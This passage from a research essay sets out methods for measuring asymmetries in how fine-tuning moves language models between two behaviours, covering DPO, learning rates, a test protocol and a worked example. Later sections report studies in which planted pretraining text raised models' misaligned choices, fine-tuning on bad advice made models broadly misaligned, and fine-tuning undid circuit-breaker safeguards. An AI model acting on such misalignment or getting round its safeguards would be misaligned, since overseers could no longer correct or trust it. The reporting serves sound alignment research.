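Unequal starting confidence alone makes A look about twice as hard to leave under cross-entropy and about ten times as hard under policy gradient. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% shrinks the ratio of the two models' training times but leaves the difference unchanged, because both models take the same time to cover that range.

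Longer training is enough to produce the unequal confidence. Starting from even odds, cross-entropy takes 8.4 units of t to reach 88% and 103 to reach 99%. This difference may not show up in the behavior rates. If the experimenter always takes the most likely reply instead of sampling, both models show their behavior 100% of the time. Even with sampling, models at 99.9% and 99.99% would probably both score 100% on 200 test prompts, but the second would take ten times as long to switch with policy gradient.

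Learning also slows down as the learner approaches certainty. This slowdown, called saturation, can hide a real preference. Suppose the starting model already gives reply A 88% of the time, and we use cross-entropy to train one copy toward A and another toward B for 100 units each. Each copy ends up giving the reply it was trained toward about 99% of the time. Switching the A copy to B then takes 5.64 units, and switching the B copy to A takes 5.53, so the starting preference has almost disappeared from the gap. For the simple Bayesian learner, by contrast, the gap stays the same however long the first round lasts.

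### When successes are rare

The policy gradient equation describes an average over infinitely many samples, but in practice the model makes only a few attempts at each prompt. A behavior with a 1% probability per attempt has a 92% chance of not appearing in eight attempts, and one with a 12% probability has a 36% chance.

The delay can be worse when there are more than two possible replies. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a simulation in which a learner with a bad starting point stayed near an inferior choice for about 8 million iterations, though the method eventually finds the best one. A bonus for varied choices made it much faster. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the delay to choices that do worse than average. Training away from these can strengthen the choice that already dominates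 and can even make the best choice less likely at first. They prove that, for simple problems with a single decision, a modified update escapes in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. Cross-entropy has the same advantage in the two-reply learner, where its switching time grows roughly in proportion to the logit, while policy gradient's grows exponentially.

Some newer methods fall between the two. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the expansion

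log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

and shows that ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only the first term. The proposed method, MaxRL, adds more terms as the number of attempts grows. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), G attempts give the first G − 1 terms. With eight attempts, a prompt with a success probability of 1% therefore gets a weight of about 6.8, compared with 1 in ordinary reinforcement learning and 100 with the full logarithm. Even the number of attempts per prompt can thus change how much harder it looks to leave the more confident model's behavior.

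### Averaging over tokens and rescaling by Adam

Another choice is how to combine the losses on the tokens of an answer. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) writes the fine-tuning loss as a sum over tokens, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) divides its loss by the number of tokens.

The choice between averaging and summing the loss over tokens affects training as well as the score. Suppose English answers have 20 tokens, Spanish answers have 60, and again only the first token matters. Averaging scales the gradient on that token by 1/20 for English and 1/60 for Spanish. The learner above would then need 112 units of t for English and 335 for Spanish to raise the probability of the new language from 1% to 50%. With a sum, it would need 5.6 for either language. If every token needed the same adjustment, however,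 averaging would be fairer.

Adam would remove most of the extra asymmetry that policy gradient produces, but not the part that comes directly from unequal confidence. It divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the root mean square of its recent values, so a constant factor such as 1/60 drops out. If the gradient changes slowly, z moves by about one learning rate per step with any of these losses. The two switches in the earlier example then take 4.6 and 2.0 units, a ratio of 2.3.

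Adam corrects less when the signal is intermittent. If only 8% of steps produce a gradient, and those gradients are all the same size, the average gradient is 8% of that size and the root mean square is 28% of it. The average update is the ratio of the two, about 28% of a full step. Adam also can't correct an imbalance within a batch. If a batch mixes long and short answers and the loss averages over all their tokens, the long answers have more influence on the direction of the update.

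Without such rescaling, small gradients require a higher learning rate. Tang and colleagues could pass a preference from one model to another with plain SGD, but only at a much higher learning rate than they needed with Adam. If they had tried SGD only at Adam's usual rate, they might have concluded that the student was resistant to learning the preference.

### Losses that compare two answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Its loss is

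−log σ(β [log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the probability the model gives an answer, π_ref the probability a frozen reference model gives it, and β a setting the developer picks. The reference is usually the model as it was before DPO. An experimenter could run a two-way test by training on the same pairs twice and exchanging the chosen and rejected answers.

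In the two-reply learner, the expression in square brackets is the distance that z has moved from its starting point z₀, so

dz/dt = β σ(−β(z − z₀)).

A confident model therefore starts moving as fast as an unsure one, but it has further to go, and its learning slows as it moves. With β = 0.1, reaching even odds takes 104.4 units from 99% and 42.1 units from 88%, a ratio of 2.5. With β = 1, it takes 103.1 and 8.4 units, a ratio of about 12. Changing β alone can make the same pair of models look mildly or extremely asymmetric.

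With longer answers, DPO also tends to lower the rejected answer's probability much more than it raises the chosen one's, and it often lowers both. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose three replies have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training takes one step of size 1 to lower the logarithm of the third reply's probability. The new probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second reply loses more than half its probability even though training did not penalize it, and the first reply, which was already dominant, gains what the other two lose. The effect is worst when the rejected answer is already unlikely.

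If the chosen and rejected replies are single tokens after the same prompt, raising the probability of the chosen token offsets this side effect. Longer answers soon diverge, and the later tokens of the rejected answer then follow different text from those of the chosen answer, so they lack this offset. Ren and Sutherland confirmed the pattern in Pythia and Qwen models trained on 5,000 preference pairs. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of a sequence made of the model's own most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63, while the chosen answers became less likely. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the chosen answers became steadily more likely.

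*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the effect on Pythia-410M under several losses. With standard DPO, the log-probability fell by 26.35 for rejected answers and by 11.90 for chosen ones. For the chosen answers, a variant called IPO reduced the fall to about 1, while another, Cal-DPO, produced a rise of about 1. The paper's own method, which weakens the push against rejected answers that are already improbable, produced a rise of 1.2 to 1.3. The model and preference data were the same, so the loss alone could determine whether training made the chosen answers more or less likely.

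The effect also depends on the examples and on earlier training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin et al. (2025) call the drop in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They reduced the harm by filtering out the training pairs that contributed most to this displacement. *From r to Q\** (2024) reports that preferred answers became less likely during DPO when supervised fine-tuning had come first, but that their likelihood showed little trend when it had not.

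This matters for a two-way test mainly because leaving A and reaching B may be separate events. An English model trained to prefer Spanish answers might stop giving good English answers well before it starts giving Spanish ones, with the probability shifting to repetitive text instead. The switch would then seem to need little training if the experimenter measured the loss of English, but a large or even infinite amount if they measured when the model began answering in Spanish.

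### Order effects in DPO

Earlier preference training can leave a mark even when the final settings are identical. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained Mistral-7B in two ways, each with five random seeds. One path used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. The scores below show how much more probable the models found correct answers than incorrect ones, so higher is better:

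| Test | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that a period of stronger preference training causes losses that remain after β comes back down. But the second path had twice as many steps. There was no run of 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the extra training could explain the difference just as well. A second statistical test of the logic result gave a p-value of 0.0625. The tests had only three logic questions and two about false claims, and the scores varied a lot. A separate run at β = 0.01 scored +1.25 on resistance to false claims, far from the five-seed average of −0.75. The experiment is suggestive evidence of path dependence in capabilities, but much weaker evidence about traits.

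### The learning rate

The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which is t in the two-reply learner, can be a very poor basis for comparing runs at different learning rates. Researchers found this in 2026 when they tested it on model organisms.

In one of their settings, Qwen3-235B answered in Spanish when a flag in the prompt was 0 and in English otherwise. The researchers trained it further only on Spanish answers to prompts with the flag at 0, which was consistent with the original rule. They then checked whether the model had also started to answer in Spanish when the flag called for English. Other settings used the same design for mentioning elephants or cats, writing in capitals, and speaking like an adult or a child. All the runs used Adam and LoRA, with learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.001.

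The old behavior often remained in the low-rate runs, even when their product of learning rate and steps was 4 to 56 times the amount that had been enough to remove it at a high rate. At one tenth of the rate, this means 40 to 560 times as many steps, whereas ten times as many would be enough if only the product mattered. The low end of the range is uncertain, because repeated runs varied enough for the researchers to use error bars of a factor of four, but the larger differences are well beyond that.

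They did not establish the cause. Removing the old rule may depend on the slower kind of change that Luo and colleagues found in representations, which took time proportional to the inverse square of the learning rate.

At high learning rates, many of the models that lost the old behavior also got worse at olympiad problems and at following instructions. Training on a small number of good answers, about 40 in one case, often restored most of the lost performance. The researchers therefore suspect that the high rate had suppressed these capabilities only shallowly. It could have done the same to the old behavior, so quick removal at a high rate doesn't prove that the trait is gone.

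In an ordinary two-way test, the new examples directly contradict the old behavior, which may make the learning rate less important. But a single rate could still favor one direction. If the switch to Spanish required a high rate and the switch to English did not, the measured gap would be large at a low rate and small at a high one.

### Longer pretraining and sensitivity to change

The same learning rate can also affect two models differently if one has already trained for longer. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small open model, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse on several tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It did about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

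"Harder to fine-tune" here means that the fine-tuned model performed worse, not that training took more steps. To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage after longer pretraining. A lower rate could limit the damage but sometimes kept the model from learning the new task well.

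This could also explain the faster rebound that Ji and colleagues saw in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. If later checkpoints are more sensitive to any change in their weights, the same updates would disrupt a recently trained behavior more, even without a pull toward the pretrained state. This is a conjecture, because Springer and colleagues measured the loss of general abilities rather than of traits. But it suggests that a model that changes a lot in a few steps may be fragile rather than predisposed to the new behavior.

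### The stopping point

During DPO, whether the chosen answer becomes more or less likely can depend on when training ends. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a run in which the chosen answer became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while the rejected answer declined throughout. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that as the rejected answer becomes less probable, each further push against it lowers the probability of other answers more. An experimenter who stopped early would conclude that the model was learning the new behavior, but might conclude that it was resisting if they stopped late.

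In October 2026, Tang and colleagues compared two directions of training in subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a teacher's preference from unrelated data, such as the number sequences in the owl experiment. They gave a teacher a liking for dogs, trained a student from a different base model on the teacher's numbers, and then swapped the roles of the two base models. The preference often passed much more easily in one direction than in the other. For most pairs the stronger direction stayed the same throughout training, but they also found a reversal.

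The clear exception was the pair Rerun1234 and Modern1234, two versions of Pythia-160M pretrained with the same nominal settings. At first, slightly more of the preference passed from Rerun1234 to Modern1234 than the other way. The asymmetry reversed between steps 6,250 and 12,500 and then kept growing. One possible reason is that Modern1234 does not keep what it learns. When it learned from a teacher built on its own base model, its preference for dogs fell to 11% of its peak by step 25,000, while five of the eleven models tested this way kept more than 80%.

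The asymmetry also depended on how Tang and colleagues measured transfer. Between models with 160 million and 410 million weights, the average rise in the probability of the preferred animal did not differ significantly by direction (p = 0.18). When they divided the rise by the student's original probability of naming that animal, transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was stronger (p = 0.043).

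Unlike a two-way test, these comparisons change both the student and the teacher between directions. A model may be good at passing on a preference and poor at acquiring one, which would produce an asymmetry even if neither model favored dogs to begin with. A similar problem can arise when the A-model and the B-model generate each other's training examples, as in Ji and colleagues' resistance experiment, because the gap then depends partly on how well each model teaches.

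## How should a two-way test be designed and checked?

A full two-way test needs four code lengths, which anyone who can fine-tune a model could measure. Most of the work is ruling out other causes of a gap.

### The protocol

1. Choose one set of prompts and write two answers to each, one showing A and one showing B. Keep a separate set of prompts, preferably of a different kind, for testing.
2. Match the two sets of answers in length, error rate, writer and system prompt.
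3. Before any training, write down the threshold, the learning rates and the size of gap that would count as a result.
4. Train one copy of the starting model on the A answers and another on the B answers. Use the same number of examples in the same order, a constant learning rate and a single pass through the data. Record the loss on each batch before the model trains on it.
5. Reset the optimizer and swap the data, so that the A-model trains on the B answers and the B-model on the A answers.
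6. At regular intervals, sample replies to the test prompts and count how many show each behavior.
7. Repeat everything with at least five random seeds and three learning rates, using every rate in both directions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the kind of dataset needed in step 1, with 6,000 medical questions that each have a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. For financial advice, only the risky answers were available, so the researchers had another model write prudent ones of similar length and tone. The two sets of financial answers therefore come from different sources, which could itself create a gap.

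Using the same seed and data order in both arms makes small effects easier to detect. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes pairs of pretraining runs that differed in a single row of one 256-row batch. Fifty steps later, the loss on the inserted passage still differed by about 0.04 nats, in the same direction for all eight seeds.

The intervals should cover variation between training runs as well as between prompts, which is feasible because fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) averaged its results over eight prompt formats, half of which listed the answer options in reverse order to guard against a preference for the first option. But each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so it was trained only once, and the error bars show only variation between formats.

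Equal amounts of training can leave the two models unequally confident, and that difference alone can create a gap. The experimenter should therefore save checkpoints during the first round, find one where the more confident model's log-odds match the other model's final log-odds, and run a fifth switch from that checkpoint. Behavior rates are too coarse for this matching.

The fifth run should supplement the equal-data comparison, not replace it. For the simple learner with two hypotheses, models with equal log-odds need the same amount of data to switch, so matching removes the gap that reveals the prior. For the learner with a Beta(9,1) prior on A, matching can even reverse the gap. Ten A examples raise its probability of A to 95%, but it takes 170 B examples to raise its probability of B to 95%. The A-model then needs 18 B examples to reach even odds, while the B-model needs 162 A examples,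 even though the learner favored A from the start.

### Controls

Each control repeats part of the test in a setting where one possible cause is missing or reversed.

| Control | Procedure | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pair | Train the model to end its replies with one of two made-up words that it finds equally likely at the start | There should be no gap. If there is one, the procedure is biased |
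| Random network | Run the test from random weights | A gap that remains comes from the data or the architecture, not from pretraining |
| Swapped labels | Reverse the target but keep the structure of the data | A gap that stays with the dataset instead of following the behavior comes from the data |
| Model that never had the trait | Teach A to a matched model with no earlier training in A | If the B-model learns A faster than this model, it probably retained something |

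For yes-or-no opinions, the experimenter can swap labels by inverting every answer, as in the study of politicians' positions. For languages, if the first Spanish answers were translated from English, the experimenter should build a second pair of datasets from Spanish originals and their English translations.

The random network will need far more data than a pretrained model and may be unable to learn a complicated trait at all, so this control works best with small networks and simple behaviors.

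The last control usually means pretraining a new model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to learning the missing material after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of it. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to a model pretrained on unfiltered data, which disrupted its internal processing of the same material. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid that safeguard, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing material.

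Filtering may not produce an equally clean reference model for a trait. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two smaller chat models from another team, one of which was pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general propensities. An experimenter should check how often the reference model shows the trait before treating it as a model that never had it.

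### Reading the residual

The four runs give the four code lengths in the identity derived earlier, and so the residual

D = [L(B|A) − L(A|B)] − [L(B) − L(A)].

The first bracket is the gap after the swap, and the second is the difference already present in the starting model. Each dataset's entropy cancels in D because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, but the gap on its own still needs the entropy correction.

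If D is close to zero and its interval is narrow compared with the gap, the swap has added nothing, and later tests of similar traits could perhaps skip the second round. If D is far from zero, the order of training matters. It has made A harder to leave if D is positive, and B harder to leave if D is negative.

A wide interval around zero is compatible with a large effect of order, so it doesn't justify skipping the swap. The experimenter should also compare D across learning rates. If D changes sign or nearly vanishes at some rates, the optimizer is a more likely cause than anything about the trait. A small D doesn't rule out a difference between the datasets.

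### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter tests English (A) against Spanish (B), with 600 paired examples and five seeds. The threshold is 180 out of 200 test replies in the new language. One seed gives these counts:

| New examples | English model: replies in Spanish | Spanish model: replies in English |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 131 |
| 100 | 22 | 184 |
| 200 | 75 | 191 |
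| 300 | 149 | 195 |
| 350 | 171 | 196 |
| 400 | 183 | 197 |

Switching took 400 examples in one direction and 100 in the other, so the gap for this seed is 300. The 95% interval for 183 replies out of 200 is about 87% to 95%, so the true crossing could easily be one checkpoint away. Across the five seeds, the gaps are 250, 250, 300, 350 and 250 examples. Their mean is 280, with a 95% interval of roughly 225 to 335.

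The average code lengths, after subtracting the entropy of the answers, are:

| Run | Bits |
|---|---|
| Starting model to English, L(A) | 300 |
| Starting model to Spanish, L(B) | 900 |
| English model to Spanish, L(B\|A) | 1,500 |
| Spanish model to English, L(A\|B) | 700 |

The gap is 1,500 − 700 = 800 bits. The starting model accounts for 900 − 300 = 600 of them, which leaves D = 200. Across the five seeds, D is 160, 240, 190, 230 and 180, which gives a 95% interval of about 158 to 242. The order of training therefore contributed about a quarter of the gap.

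Next come the checks:

- **Made-up words:** The gap is 15 bits, with an interval from −45 to 75, so there is no sign of a biased procedure.
- **Reversed translation:** With Spanish originals and English translations, the gap is 740 bits instead of 800. The direction of translation therefore had only a small effect.
- **Learning rate:** The gap is 830 bits at a third of the original rate and 710 at three times that rate.
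- **Equal confidence:** Starting the English model from an earlier, less confident checkpoint reduces the gap from 280 to 220 examples. Some of the 60 examples may still reflect the prior, because the prior helped make the English model more confident.
- **Random weights:** A small network trained from scratch on a larger set of similar answers shows a gap of 40 bits, with an interval from −30 to 110.

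The starting model favored English, probably because of its pretraining, and training on English first made the preference somewhat harder to reverse. The check against the random network is weaker evidence than the other checks because that network differs in size from the tested model. The experimenter had no model that had never learned English, so the result doesn't show how much of the quick return to English was relearning. It also doesn't show whether 600 bits is a strong or weak prior, because nobody has established what gap a known prior would produce.

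### Planting a known prior

To calibrate the gap, researchers could pretrain a series of small models on text that is identical except for the proportions of A and B, such as 1:9, 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1, and run the full test on each. If the gap measures prior strength, it should be near zero at 1:1, grow steadily as the share of A rises, and have the opposite sign when B is more common.

The total amount of A and B text should vary too. The gap also depends on how firmly the learner holds a preference, as with the Beta(9,1) and Beta(90,10) learners, so a lopsided ratio in a little text could produce the same gap as a milder ratio in a lot of text.

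The doses could be built as they were for the medical dataset, where the researchers replaced between 1% and 99% of the correct answers with harmful answers to the same questions. Each larger dose contained all the harmful answers in the smaller ones, so the training data for any two models differed only in the additional replacements.

Each dose needs its own model. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports an experiment with canaries, which are strings planted in training data to measure memorization. When every canary appeared four times, the median memorization score was 1.07. When canaries that appeared four times were mixed with others that appeared up to 256 times, their median score rose to 13.29. The mixed runs also contained about 21 times as many canary examples, so the cause of the increase is uncertain, but one model with several doses can't provide a clean calibration curve.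 Canaries also scored higher when they appeared in the last quarter of training than in the first, so the doses have to be timed the same way in every model.

### What planted data has shown so far

Existing studies have planted traits or rules and measured how often they appear or how long they last, but not the learnability gap. Li and Sreedhar (2026) came close in *Natural Ungrokking*, using a network with 11.5 million weights. One rule they studied was the use of "an" before a vowel. They changed "an" to "a" in a chosen share of the relevant places in a corpus of simple stories, then trained models on the edited text. Average accuracy fell from 0.96 with no changes to 0.67 when 50% of the places were changed, 0.49 at 67%, 0.29 at 75%, 0.13 at 90% and 0 at 100%.

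Restoring a rule was much harder. When trained on ordinary web text, the network first learned to use "she" after a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because she", but later went back to "he". Li and Sreedhar added supporting examples at up to three times the density that had sustained this rule in the stories. No run recovered the rule while also passing a control that checked whether the network still handled sentences with boys' names. Concentrating the examples before the point where the network usually went back to "he" didn't help either.

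A gap might therefore vary with the dose of one behavior but not the other. But the removals used the story corpus and the restoration attempts used web text, so the difference between the corpora may partly explain the asymmetry. All the runs also started from random weights, whereas a two-way test would continue training an existing model.

Tice and colleagues planted a trait in much larger models, with 6.9 billion weights. They generated documents in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved either well or badly, and added them to the pretraining data. Some models received about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents spread throughout training, and others about 0.5 billion near the end. All the models then had the same fine-tuning and preference training. These are the shares of questions on which they chose the misaligned of two options:

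| Planted documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Bad behavior, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad behavior, last 9% of training | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad behavior, last 1% of training | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Good behavior, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good behavior, last 9% of training | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good behavior, last 1% of training | 0.9% | 15.2% |

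Planted text clearly changed the models' behavior, and much of the change survived post-training. But the effect didn't grow steadily with the amount of text. The largest amount of text about bad behavior had the smallest effect before post-training, and afterward that model behaved better than the one trained without planted documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. Each condition had only one run, so chance could also have contributed.

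They then tested persistence in two ways. After another 728 million tokens of harmless training on multiple-choice questions and Python, the models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, rather than drifting back toward their pretraining levels, which the elasticity account of Ji and colleagues would predict. They also fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and all four became broadly misaligned, including the one with good behavior planted throughout. A low initial misalignment rate therefore did not reliably protect a model against training in the other direction.

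Their early and late doses differed in size as well as timing, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the amount constant. They inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same reflections only near the end. Both then had the same post-training. In models with 3 billion weights, early placement reduced the rate of risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than late placement did. In models with 1.7 billion weights and a fifth as much pretraining, the difference was only about 4 points, so a calibration curve from small models may not apply to larger ones.

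The same dose also produced traits of different durability. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models with early reflections still made better choices than the others, though all the models got worse. Their resistance to harmful requests, however, was no more durable than the others'. On one test, the success rate of such requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across all the models. A calibration curve for one trait may therefore not hold for another, even in the same model.

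### Cheaper estimates of a prior

The estimate that needs the least compute is the probability that the starting model gives to each behavior, since it requires no training. An experimenter can score the A and B answers to each test prompt and average the difference in log-probability, or sample replies and count them. This measures the model's initial preference but not its resistance to change, as the two Beta learners show. The planted documents also show this. Documents about good behavior reduced misaligned choices to 0.9% when they were added late, compared with 9.2% when they were spread throughout, but the order reversed after post-training.

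Another option is to use neutral prompts, which give no reason to prefer either behavior. For English and Spanish, these might be bare numbers or the names of cities. Truly neutral wording is hard to find. In a study by Tice and colleagues, the post-trained model that had seen no planted documents chose the misaligned option 34.9% of the time without a system prompt and 41.0% of the time when told only that it was an AI assistant. Averaging over many wordings reduces this problem.

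The first round of the two-way test takes about half as much compute as the full test and, unlike the initial probability, reflects how readily the model changes. A researcher comparing many traits could run the first round on all of them and the full test on a few to check whether D is small.

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, estimated a prior by asking Llama 3 8B to guess an answer before it had seen the input. They studied tasks with a single correct answer, such as counting letters, where the model tends to give common numbers like multiples of ten. By comparing these guesses with the model's internal predictions on the real task, they found which layers the prior influenced. An experimenter could adapt this method to a trait by asking the model for the opening words of a reply before showing it the question.

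They also measured how easily the prior could be overcome. Adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" raised accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2% on counting and from 12.8% to 46.3% on forming acronyms, but only from 31.9% to 34.5% on decoding a simple cipher. Fine-tuning a single layer on 2,000 to 8,000 examples raised the three scores to 72.3%, 99.9% and 99.4%, even though none of the test answers appeared in training. The improvement was much smaller on tasks where the prior had little influence, such as multiplying large numbers. A prior can be strong enough to override an answer the model can work out, yet still be overcome by an extra sentence in the prompt or a short round of training.
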